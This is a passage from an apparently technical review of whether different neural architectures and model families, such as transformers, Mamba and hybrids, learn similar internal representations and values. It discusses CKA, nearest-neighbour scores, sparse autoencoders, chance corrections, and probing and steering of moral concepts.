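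The largest near-matched comparison is between Olmo 3 7B, a transformer, and Olmo Hybrid 7B. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the hybrid model, in which three quarters of the layers use Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, instead of attention to nearby text. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, and the hybrid trained on up to 6 trillion tokens with nearly the same settings as Olmo 3.

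The two models have different strengths. After pretraining, the hybrid scored higher than the transformer on mathematics (27.0 against 23.3) and lower on code (17.1 against 19.6). The researchers then extended both models to long texts with the same method and tested them on RULER, a benchmark of finding and using information in long documents. The transformer led by 95.8 to 92.8 at 4,000 tokens, but the hybrid led by 76.9 to 70.9 at 64,000.

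Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on the same data with the same optimiser settings. They measured prediction error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. At the largest size, the error was 0.669 for the hybrid, 0.677 for a pure Gated DeltaNet model, 0.682 for the transformer and 0.718 for a Mamba-2 model. Of the two purely recurrent models, Gated DeltaNet did better than the transformer and Mamba-2 did worse, so a result about recurrent models in general may not hold for a particular one. The differences also show that these models have not all reached the common minimum that the cross-entropy argument assumes.

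These are differences in skill. But the team also gave the hybrid part of Olmo 3's later training, using the same instruction examples and preference pairs in the final stages. Comparing the two finished models' choices would come close to a direct test of whether architecture affects preferences, although the data for the middle stage of training and for reasoning differ slightly.

### Two ways to compare representations

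Two models that predict similar words may still represent text differently internally. Researchers can't compare the models' activity directly, because one network's 50th dimension has no particular relation to another's. Instead, they compare which inputs each model represents similarly.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does this with the kernels described earlier, the tables of inner products between all pairs of inputs. The first step is to subtract each network's average vector. If K_ij is then the inner product of inputs i and j in one network, and L_ij the inner product of the same inputs in the other,

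CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √(Σ K_ij² × Σ L_ij²)

CKA is 1 if the two tables are identical up to scale. For example, two networks might each place the words north, east, south and west at the four points of a compass. In each network, a word has an inner product of 1 with itself, −1 with the word opposite it and 0 with the other two. The second network swaps north and east, so the tables agree on the four 1s but not on which words are opposites. The numerator is 4 and the sum of squares for each table is 8, so CKA is 4/√(8 × 8) = 0.5. If the second network had instead rotated all four words together, CKA would be 1.

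The mutual nearest-neighbour score looks only at close inputs. For each input, it takes the k nearest inputs in each network and counts how many appear in both lists:

score = average over inputs of (number of shared neighbours / k)

With k = 2, the north word's neighbours are the east and west words in the first network and the east and south words in the second. Each word has one of its two neighbours in common across the networks, so the score is again 0.5.

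The lowest score these layouts can get on either measure is 0.5, so a score of 0.5 does not indicate partial agreement. If the second network placed the four words on its compass at random, CKA would be 1 a third of the time and 0.5 otherwise, averaging 0.67. With only two inputs, CKA is always 1, because centring puts them opposite each other in any network. More generally, CKA tends to be too high when there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions.

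Comparisons of real networks also need a baseline. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained, randomly initialized language models had higher CKA with one another than trained models did. A high CKA therefore doesn't show that two networks have learned the same things from their data.

### Pythia against Mamba

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026), in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, applied both measures to transformers and state-space models. Their main pair, Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, were both trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. A second pair, Falcon-7B and FalconMamba-7B, come from the same developer but may not have been trained on the same data. The study also includes Jamba2, a hybrid with both kinds of layer.

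In the transformers, a single direction in the representations accounts for a disproportionate share of the variation between tokens, while the state-space models spread the variation much more evenly. Attention seems to cause this concentration, because in Jamba2 the dominant direction grows after every attention layer and shrinks again over the Mamba layers that follow. Both kinds of layer are in the same network and were trained on the same corpus, so a difference in data can't explain the pattern.

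The dominant direction appears to have little to do with factual knowledge. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz trained simple classifiers to recover facts, such as a person's occupation, from the models' activity. Classifiers limited to the same number of dimensions were about equally accurate for both architectures. Removing the directions with the most variation also did similar damage to both.

The two models looked more alike within a narrow topic. CKA averaged 0.52 on general text and 0.78 among sentences that expressed the same relation, such as a country and its official language. The gap remained when the researchers rescaled the activity so that no direction dominated. Part of the gap may still come from sample size, because CKA rises when inputs are few, and a single relation supplies far fewer examples than the 10,000 tokens of general text.

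The nearest-neighbour result is more convincing. The researchers took 10,000 tokens and compared each token's ten nearest neighbours between networks. Two unrelated networks would share about 0.1% of these neighbours by chance, so a high score is unlikely to be a coincidence. Pythia and Mamba shared a large proportion at corresponding depths, and so did the Falcon pair.

The local agreement also appeared early. After 5,000 training steps, about 4% of the total, Pythia already resembled the finished Mamba about as much as it resembled its own finished version. Its overall geometry did not settle until about 25% of training. The Parc models agreed closely in their predictions after 80 steps. Both results suggest that architectures quickly agree on whatever is easiest to learn from a corpus, such as which words are common and which are used alike, but they are weaker evidence about what the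 models learn later.

### Matching features one by one

CKA and neighbour scores measure how similar two representations are, but not what they have in common. Comparing single neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, show how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose a neuron in one network responds to a single feature, and its best match in another network mixes that feature equally with two others. Their correlation is only 1/√3, or about 0.58, even if both networks represent the same features. In their small artificial networks, changing only the random seed distributed shared features differently across neurons.

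A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the features themselves. It is a second, simpler network that rewrites a model's activity x as a sum of a few items from a long list:

f_i = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ f_i d_i

Here f_i is the strength of feature i, d_i is the direction that the feature adds, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts w, b and d to reduce the sum of the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² and a penalty on the total strength Σ f_i. The penalty makes most features zero for any one input.

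Suppose two neurons carry three features, with honesty along (1, 0), kindness along (−0.5, 0.87) and formality along (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder has learned these directions, with w_i = d_i and b_i = 0. For activity of (2, 0), the products w_i · x are 2, −1 and −1, so the feature strengths are 2, 0 and 0. The autoencoder identifies only honesty, although the first neuron also responds to kindness and formality. Another network could hold the same three directions turned by 90 degrees. Honesty would then affect only the second neuron, so the networks would look different when compared neuron by neuron, but an autoencoder would find the same three features in both.

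In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used this method on Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which were both trained on the Pile and use the same tokenizer. They trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer and recorded each feature's strength over a million tokens. They then matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature that correlated with it most strongly. They also measured how well Pythia matched another Pythia trained with a different seed, and how well two autoencoders for the same Pythia matched each other.

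| What differs | Average correlation with the best match |
|---|---|
| The autoencoder's training only | 0.81 |
| The autoencoder and Pythia's seed | 0.76 |
| The autoencoder and the architecture | 0.74 |

Unlike the Parc correlations, this result includes a comparison with seeds. Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. A perfect match would score 1, so the autoencoder's own randomness had a much larger effect. The features also appeared in a similar order in both models. For example, a feature in the fourth of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one near the eighth of Mamba's 24.

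The best matches were mostly simple features, such as ones that respond to a single word or punctuation mark. Features with more complex themes usually correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8, and they also matched less well across seeds. Features for value-related concepts such as flattery and fairness are presumably complex too, so the average correlation probably overstates how closely two networks agree on them.

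Wang and colleagues also compared the models' induction circuits, which continue repeated patterns. If "Clarissa Dalloway" appears in a text and "Clarissa" appears again later, the circuit raises the probability of "Dalloway". Mamba and transformers have similarly structured induction circuits, but Mamba often stores information about a token one position late, while processing the next token. A small component that blends each token with its neighbours causes this delay. The researchers found no such tendency in transformers.

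A more recent study reports much stronger agreement, but its main figure is hard to interpret. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99.98% of Mamba-130M's features align with a feature of Pythia-70M. The researchers scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both are active by the number on which at least one is. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and anything above 0.35 counted as aligned. The researchers acknowledge that they have no baseline for chance. Two unrelated features that are each active on half of all tokens would score 0.33 (25% divided by 75%), so a score above 0.35 may be weak evidence of alignment.

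### The same pattern without the same knowledge

Numbers allow a more exact test because it is clear what a network ought to know about them. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, using the same tokenizer. They examined the vectors each network learned for the numbers 0 to 999. In every architecture, the vectors had patterns that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as one would expect from a network that tracks whether a number is even and what its last digit is.

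The researchers then trained a simple classifier to read the last digit from the vectors. It was right about 87% of the time for the transformer and about 80% for a Gated DeltaNet network. For an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, it did no better than chance (10%), even though the LSTM's repeating pattern was stronger than the transformer's.

Fu and colleagues prove that a network's representations of numbers can have a repeating pattern even when no linear classifier can separate the numbers by last digit. The pattern only requires that the average vector for numbers ending in 3, say, differs from the average for those ending in 4. If individual numbers scatter widely around these averages, the groups overlap too much to separate. The raw frequencies of numbers in the corpus have the same repeating pattern, so a network can pick it up without learning anything about digits. A researcher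 who looked only for the pattern would have concluded that all the architectures had converged.

Two further results make it hard to attribute the difference to broad types of architecture. When the team added residual connections to the LSTM, which let information bypass a layer, the last digit became readable there too. And the ranking of the other networks depended on the optimiser, the rule that turns errors into parameter changes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the results for the last digit were:

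| Optimiser | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 72.1 | 80.1 |
| Muon | 85.4 | 76.7 |

When both are trained on the same text, Mamba-2 learns numbers better than the transformer with one optimiser and worse with the other. A study that used only one optimiser could have found either architecture better, depending on which optimiser it used. The same problem would arise in an experiment on preferences, and few studies train each architecture in more than one way.

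### The same material in a different order

Two networks can also train on the same examples in different orders. For language models, the order matters about as much as the starting parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final prediction error for sets of five 300-million-parameter models. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) brings the number of training runs for the Pythia suite of transformers to 50, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Each seed sets both the starting parameters and the data order.

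Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, isolated the effect of training order, using a small image network and handwritten digits. Two copies of the network started with identical parameters. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same images in the same sequence. Mutlu repeated the experiment with 20 seeds.

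In 16 of the 20 pairs, the two copies reached accuracies within 0.2 percentage points of each other. They still disagreed on 3.06% of images, and their internal activity still differed, with a CKA of about 0.86 averaged over two layers. Five pairs trained together for 50,000 steps, and by the end their CKA was lower still, at about 0.81. So long identical training did not remove the effect of the earlier order, at least in this network.

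A disagreement of 3% is close to the maximum for networks this accurate. After 10,000 shared steps, the copies had average error rates of 1.40% and 1.52%. They can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, which is at most 2.92% of the total, and they disagreed on 2.74%. They seem to have made almost entirely separate mistakes. The copies agree on clear images because both find the correct answer, but they hardly agree at all on the rest. Preference questions often have no clearly correct answer in the data, so high agreement on easy questions may be a poor guide to agreement on preferences.

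Despite their internal difference, the two copies represented the digits about equally well. When Mutlu trained new classifiers on each copy's internal activity, with 500 examples of each digit, both reached practically the same accuracy. The network's design may affect how long the difference lasts. When Mutlu replaced the activation function with a similar one that never switches a unit off completely, disagreement after 50,000 steps fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. The internal difference shrank in all five pairs, but standard tests on so few pairs were not significant.

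The experiment used one tiny network and an extreme change of order, whereas developers normally shuffle their text. But developers do train language models in stages, first on web text, then on instructions, then on preference data. Two models could have the same data overall and still differ because they received it in different stages.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Networks that agree on familiar inputs can differ much more on unfamiliar ones. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six runs of one speech recognition model that started from the same parameters and differed only in their random seed, which affected the order of the data and which units were switched off during training. On new recordings from LibriSpeech, the collection the model had trained on, the runs' word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of one another. On Common Voice, a different collection, they were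 up to 8.57 points apart, and the run with the lowest error on LibriSpeech had the highest.

That study had only one architecture. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of architecture and data in 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some models with different architectures had trained on the same dataset, and some with the same architecture had trained on different ones, although the models were not a designed experiment.

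For materials similar to the training data, the dataset affected models' representations more than the architecture did. For example, an eSEN model and an EquiformerV2 model both trained on the OMat24 dataset represented materials more similarly than two eSEN models trained on different datasets. But for molecules unlike the training data, models with the same architecture were the most similar. This fits the theoretical argument that inductive bias determines what a model learns where the data don't.

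Architecture dominated on the unfamiliar molecules partly because the models failed in ways characteristic of their design. Nearly all of them performed poorly, and their representations lost much of the information that distinguishes one molecule from another. Preference questions are usually less unfamiliar than that. A language model may never have encountered a particular dilemma between honesty and kindness, but it has read a lot about both. These results make it plausible that architecture matters more for such a dilemma than for ordinary text, but not that it matters more than the data.

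## How alike model families are inside

Few networks share their training data as Pythia and Mamba do. The models people use come from different developers and differ in more than architecture, so comparing their internals can't isolate its effect. Agreement across so many differences would still be informative, but only if the similarity scores measure what they appear to measure, which researchers have disputed since early 2026.

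### The original measurements

The best-known measurements come from Huh and colleagues, who tested their hypothesis of a shared model of reality on two sets of existing networks. The first was 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and training images. They gave each model the same 1,000 photographs of places, compared each photograph's ten nearest neighbours across models, and counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model could handle. Models that handled many tasks closely resembled one another, while weaker ones varied more.

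The strong and weak models differed in more than competence. Most of the 78 were convolutional networks, an older design for images, and another 17 were vision transformers. Many of the convolutional networks were trained on small, specialised collections, including synthetic pictures. The strong models were probably mostly transformers, so their resemblance could come from similar data and design as easily as from competence.

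The second test compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. It checked whether images with neighbouring representations in the vision model had captions with neighbouring representations in the language model. Because nobody knows which layers should correspond, the researchers compared every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision models more closely. This trend held across three families, BLOOM, LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, although OpenLLaMA is a reproduction of LLaMA and hardly counts as an independent case.

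The highest score was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, meaning that the two networks' lists of ten neighbours had fewer than two items in common on average. This is still well above chance, since two unrelated networks would share about 1% of neighbours (10 out of 1,023). Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

The result also depended on how the researchers measured it. CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that alignment is linked with performance only when it is measured by neighbour overlap. The researchers averaged the language models' activity over all the tokens of a caption, and when they used only the last token, they found no strong agreement with vision models. A language model predicts the next token from its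 activity at the last token, and a reward model usually computes its score from the same place, so agreement was weak at the token where a preference would take effect.

Huh and colleagues also concede that a picture can hardly convey a thought such as "I believe in the freedom of speech". Most values are similarly hard to depict, so even strong agreement between vision models and language models would be weak evidence about values.

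### Chance similarity grows with width and depth

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two reasons why larger networks can get higher similarity scores without being more alike. One is width, the number of dimensions in a representation. Suppose two networks give each of n inputs a vector of d random numbers, with no relation between the networks. Their CKA ought to be zero, but working through the formula gives roughly d / (n + d). The chance value of neighbour overlap is k / (n − 1), which doesn't involve the width at all. With 1,024 inputs and ten neighbours, the chance scores are:

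| Width of both networks | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Real networks concentrate their variation in fewer directions, so their chance scores are lower, but those scores still rise with width. CKA can therefore rise across increasingly large models compared on a fixed set of inputs, even if their internal representations aren't converging.

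The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs, while a 24-layer network and an 80-layer one have 1,920. The highest of 1,920 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 288.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by estimating the chance score separately for each pair of models. With 200 shuffles, the procedure for a vision model and a language model is:

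1. Score every pair of layers on the correctly matched images and captions, and keep the highest score.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each image has an arbitrary partner, using the same shuffle for every layer. The vectors don't change, so width and depth have the same effect as before, but any real correspondence is gone.
3. Score every pair of layers again and keep the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 200 shuffled scores.
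5. Sort these together with the real score and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold, τ. Unrelated networks would exceed it at most 5% of the time.
6. Calculate (real score − τ) / (1 − τ), and count a negative result as zero.

Step 3 has to repeat the search for the best layers, because correcting each pair of layers separately and then picking the best pair would again favor deeper models.

For example, suppose a small pair of models has a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50, and a large pair has 0.80 with a threshold of 0.75. Both corrected scores are 0.20, so size explains the whole increase in CKA. The same correction lowers a neighbour overlap of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 only to 0.14.

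Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of captioned images as the original study. They then measured how strongly each score correlated with the language model's ability. The correction lowered this correlation from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA, and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures how well one set of points fits another after rotation. For neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The remaining correlation for CKA is not negligible, but the researchers see no systematic increase with model size in the corrected CKA scores.

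Neighbour overlap survives the correction for chance partly because there was little chance agreement to remove. It is also a weaker requirement than matching distances. Two networks can both place "frank" closest to "honest" and "gentle" closest to "kind", yet differ widely in how far apart they place the words in each pair. Even for close neighbours, Gröger and colleagues found agreement on which items are near but not on how near they are. They propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other, and regard it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis.

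In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues found a similar pattern in astronomy. They tested eleven families of models on images and spectra of galaxies. Models that better predicted physical quantities, such as a galaxy's mass, had more neighbours in common, but their overall geometry was no more alike.

The difference between local and global agreement could matter for preferences. A reward model trained to score an answer highly will tend to give high scores to other answers it represents similarly. If an answer has the same close neighbours in two networks, both would probably raise the scores of the same close variants. Their scores for quite different answers would depend on the larger distances between representations, where the evidence for agreement is much weaker.

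### Ten neighbours among fifteen million

A vision model and a language model may pick the same nearest neighbour in a small collection because it contains few close matches. Among 1,024 captioned images, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so both models will pick it. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

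Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by finding each network's nearest neighbours among up to 15 million captioned images. The overlap between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA-3B fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for the ten nearest neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for the single nearest.

Even an overlap of 0.008 is thousands of times the chance level. Ten items are the nearest 1% of 1,024 but less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of 15 million, so the larger collection tests much finer distinctions. When the researchers compared the nearest 1% at every size, the overlap stayed stable. The two networks are alike in their broad categories and mostly differ in the details within them. On this view, the "local" agreement that Gröger and colleagues found is also fairly coarse, since they too used ten neighbours out of 1,024.

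The tendency of more capable language models to agree more with vision models has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original comparison with 55 language models, 36 of which were not in the original set. For four tests of knowledge and reasoning, they fitted a straight line to the original models and used it to predict how well the added models would agree with vision models. The line's predictions were less accurate than using the added models' average for every model. On two tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the trend partly continued, but only when agreement was measured by neighbour overlap.

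Huh and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In their original paper, they anticipated one objection, that a caption omits much of what an image contains, and found that longer captions improved agreement. Koepke and colleagues found that this improvement levels off at 100 to 250 words, with agreement still well below that between two vision models.

The dispute began before the critique was written. A January 2026 Quanta article, excerpted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality*, quotes both sides. Phillip Isola, one of the hypothesis's four authors, argued that the similarities between models explain more than the differences. Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four and later co-wrote the critique, said, "I think they're wrong, but that's what science is about."

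Agreement between two language models is more relevant to comparing architectures trained on the same text than agreement between language and vision models, and the critique applies much less to it. OpenLLaMA-3B and OpenLLaMA-13B had the same nearest neighbour about 60% of the time, regardless of the collection's size.

Koepke and colleagues also gave six language models from several families long descriptions of photographs. For each model, they ranked all pairs of descriptions within each category of object by how far apart the model placed them. Rankings from different families correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. So models that differ in training data, tokenizer and size can organise text very similarly.

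However, a long description of a dog leaves little room for interpretation. On Wikipedia's original short captions, the correlation for a pair of models from different families was only 0.75. Preference questions are often short and open to interpretation, so 0.75 may be the better guide.

### Before and after the decision

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) describes each input by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples. These angles are similar enough across separately trained networks that part of one can work with part of another without retraining. Huh and colleagues review earlier experiments that joined vision networks, in which early layers were easier to exchange than late ones.

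In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) looked for a similar difference in language models. They studied 16 instruction-tuned models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. All are transformers, so the families differ in data, tokenizer, fine-tuning and smaller details of design. The researchers had the models answer 800 questions on mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations, and recorded each layer's activity at the last token of each question.

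A simple classifier was trained on each layer to predict whether the model would answer correctly. The first layer where the classifier beat chance was treated as the point of decision, dividing the layers into two stages. Among the 14 smaller models, CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The drop was greater than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs.

The size of the drop is uncertain. Another analysis in the same paper gives a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with 0.274. The researchers also didn't apply the shuffling correction, so chance may account for part of the 0.875. Chance can't explain the 0.274, because width only raises CKA. The term "decision" is also imprecise, since a classifier could learn to recognise hard questions from layers where the model's answer is not yet fixed.

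Similar representations did not lead to similar answers. In the middle layers, CKA was 0.906 on questions where two models gave the same answer and 0.951 where they gave different ones. The sizes of these groups varied between pairs of models, and CKA rises when there are few inputs, so the order of the two figures may not be reliable. The models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830), and neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. Mathematics was an exception, and Usama and Chang suggest the reason is that there are few correct ways to do a calculation, so models that succeed have to work similarly.

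They also tested whether models share information about correctness and use it. A classifier trained on one model's activity to predict whether that model would answer correctly could do the same for a second model with 66% accuracy. Always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time, so the shared signal is weak. Removing the directions that carried this signal changed 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a test with more questions.

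Usama and Chang conclude that models encode correctness without using it. A simpler explanation is that the classifier mostly detects how hard a question is. Difficulty would predict errors in both models, but removing information about it would not necessarily change either model's answers. Under either explanation, the two models share a representation that has little effect on their choices.

### Why untrained networks look alike

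Usama and Chang found a higher average CKA among untrained models (0.864) than among trained ones (0.612). They conclude that transformers start out similar because of their shared design, and that training makes them less similar.

Different untrained networks place many of the same questions close together. Their neighbour overlap was 0.592, compared with 0.435 for the trained networks and about 0.01 expected by chance. Their higher CKA, however, could be due to a flaw in the metric. By the formula above, two unrelated sets of 800 random vectors with 4,096 dimensions would have a CKA of 0.84, close to the untrained score. If training concentrates the variation in fewer directions, that alone would lower the chance score.

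The reason is probably the wording of the questions. An untrained transformer gives roughly equal attention to all earlier tokens, so its activity at the last token is close to an average of random vectors, one for each token in the question. Suppose two questions each have ten distinct tokens, five of which appear in both. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of the two averages is about half that of either average with itself. This holds for any random vectors, so every untrained transformer will represent questions as similar if they share many words.

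If this is right, the untrained score reflects both the shared inputs and the architecture's averaging over the context. An untrained recurrent network might give more weight to recent tokens and group the questions differently. Usama and Chang tested only transformers, so their result can't show how much the architecture contributes. Comparing untrained transformers with untrained Mamba models on the same questions would help measure this and take little compute.

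Training may still make models more alike in some respects. It may replace agreement about shared words with agreement about meaning, and a single score records only the net change. Shared wording may also raise the scores between trained models. Shuffling corrects for similarity that would arise by chance, but overlap in wording is a real relation between inputs, so it stays in the score. Some of the agreement of 0.94 to 0.98 among language models could therefore come from wording, and an untrained baseline would show how much.

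### Where preferences take effect

A chat model chooses an answer through its next-token probabilities, which it computes from its final layer. Reward models usually compute their scores from the final layer too. If the drop that Usama and Chang report is roughly right, preferences take effect where model families are least alike.

Low similarity in the late layers is not evidence that model families have different preferences. Braun and colleagues proved that networks can compute exactly the same function with different internal activity. Late layers also prepare output in each family's own token vocabulary, so they could look different even when the models would give the same answer.

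CKA compares whole layers, and most of what a layer encodes has nothing to do with values, so two models could differ sharply in how they weigh honesty with almost no effect on their similarity score. A more direct test would be to find the activity that encodes honesty in each model, change it, and measure whether the models' choices shift in the same direction and by the same amount.

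## Whether models represent values as similarly as they represent objects and facts

Several teams have located value-laden concepts inside different models and compared them. Their results bear on two separate questions, whether models represent values similarly and whether they weight them similarly. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives the example of a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Two models could both represent this act as +1 for care and −1 for respect for authority. A model that counts care double would score the act 2 − 1 = 1 and approve, while one that counts authority double would score it 1 − 2 = −1 and disapprove.

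A researcher who looked only for the two concepts would find no difference between these models, but adding one unit of care would raise approval by 2 in the first model and by 1 in the second.

### How researchers find a value and change it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activity. To find care, researchers collect texts that involve it and texts that don't, record the activity x for each, and fit

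P(care) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

The vector w points in the direction in which the probability of care rises fastest. A quicker method takes the average activity on texts with care and subtracts the average on texts without it. Steering then adds a multiple of this direction to the activity while the model produces its answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, derive the smallest push that brings the probe to a target probability:

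push = (log-odds of the target − (w · x + b)) / |w|

If w · x + b is −1, the probe gives care a probability of 27%. If |w| = 2, raising this to 90% (log-odds of 2.2) requires a push of (2.2 + 1) / 2 = 1.6.

How well the direction captures a value depends on the texts used to find it. Jin and colleagues asked GPT-4o for texts with and without the value "security", meaning safety and stability in general. Only three of the 25 most frequent words in each set appeared in both, and the texts with the value were full of words like "online" and "digital". A probe trained on them would largely detect talk of computers. The team then had GPT-4o rewrite each negative text to describe the same situation as a positive one but express the opposite value, and 17 of the 25 words appeared in both sets. Without this matching, two models could appear to share a value just because they represent the topic of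 the texts similarly.

### Moral concepts in different models

Most of this research uses Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) looked for all five in seven pretrained models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families, and in their instruction-tuned versions. All are transformers, so they differ mostly in training data and training methods.

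The team derived a direction for each foundation from about 200 short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. In every pretrained model, posts about a foundation lay further along its direction than other posts, as they should if the direction tracks that foundation. This was measured at the layer where the separation was greatest. The gaps were modest, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a post about the foundation outscores a comparison post about 55% of the time at the smallest gap and about 69% at the largest. So pretraining on different corpora produced the same five distinctions, but some of them are weak.

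Post-training then changed the gaps differently across models. The gap for care grew by 0.35 in Llama-3.1-8B and the gap for sanctity grew by 0.25 in Mistral-7B, while all five gaps shrank by 0.09 to 0.34 in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues describe these effects as specific to each model family. But no gap in Llama-3.1-70B changed by more than 0.14, so a model's family doesn't fully predict the change.

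The team also steered the models while they answered a questionnaire about moral concerns. In Mistral-7B, steering of a given relative size had an effect of 0.13 before post-training and 2.62 after it, twenty times as large. In Llama-3.1-8B the effect rose from 0.41 to 1.42, but in the Qwen models post-training reduced it by a factor of two to four. These figures are closer to value weighting than the gaps are, because they measure how much value-related activity affects the answer, and they differ far more between models. Part of the increase in Mistral could be due to the pretrained model being bad at answering questionnaires.

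In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied how 23 models represent moral concepts. They represented each virtue and vice by the average activity on its clearest examples, then measured the cosine between opposites, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for opposite directions. Most models placed authority close to subversion and care close to harm, with average cosines of 0.65 and 0.31. Only sanctity and degradation pointed away from each other in all 23 models.

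The two studies are compatible because they tested different distinctions. A story about hitting a child and one about comforting a child have much the same subject, so a model can represent both as concerning care without separating the virtue from the vice. The results for care and harm also varied across models, with a standard deviation of 0.38, larger than the average, and five of the 23 models did place the two apart.

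Li and colleagues then used DPO to train gpt-oss-20b and three sizes of Qwen3 on the same 251,334 human moral judgements. The models' accuracy on new judgements rose to between 69% and 78%. They also measured how well the similarities between actions in each model matched the similarities in the human judgements. This correlation started at 0.05 to 0.06 and barely changed. The models learned to give different moral answers with almost no change in how they represented the actions, as one would expect if preference optimisation mostly changes how a model uses its representations.

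Reblitz-Richardson's own experiment comes closest to holding the data fixed. It compares two pretrained models from the research institute Ai2, OLMo-2 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which share a tokenizer and were trained on comparable corpora. OLMo-2 is an ordinary transformer. OLMoE is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has 64 small subnetworks and uses eight of them for each token. Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to find a direction for each of the five foundations and a sixth, liberty, then measured the cosines between the directions. The average cosine ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 across the layers of OLMo-2 and from 0.22 to 0.29 across those of OLMoE. Similar averages don't show that the two models place the same values close together, but the most stable pairing in both was care with sanctity.

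The study also covered dilemmas such as the nurse's. In both models, about 12% of a dilemma's direction lay in the plane spanned by the two conflicting values, and in OLMo-2 it usually aligned about equally with each. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension between the values rather than a verdict. However, the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so nothing in their training would have led them to detect a verdict even if the model had one. The experiment is therefore evidence of how the models encode values, but not of how they weigh them against each other. The two architectures also differ fairly little, and the study used only one training run of each model.

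### A shared map of 66 values

If two models represent the relations between values alike, training on one value might spread to others in the same way. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied this with 66 values from the document in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave. They took two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of Qwen3 and trained each model toward one value at a time, for 49 of the values, once with DPO and once with SFT. They then presented the models with dilemmas between values and measured the effect of each training run on every value:

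effect = (after − before) / (1 − before) if support for the value rose

effect = (after − before) / before if it fell

For example, if a model sided with honesty in 60% of dilemmas before fairness training and 80% afterwards, the effect of that training on honesty is 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

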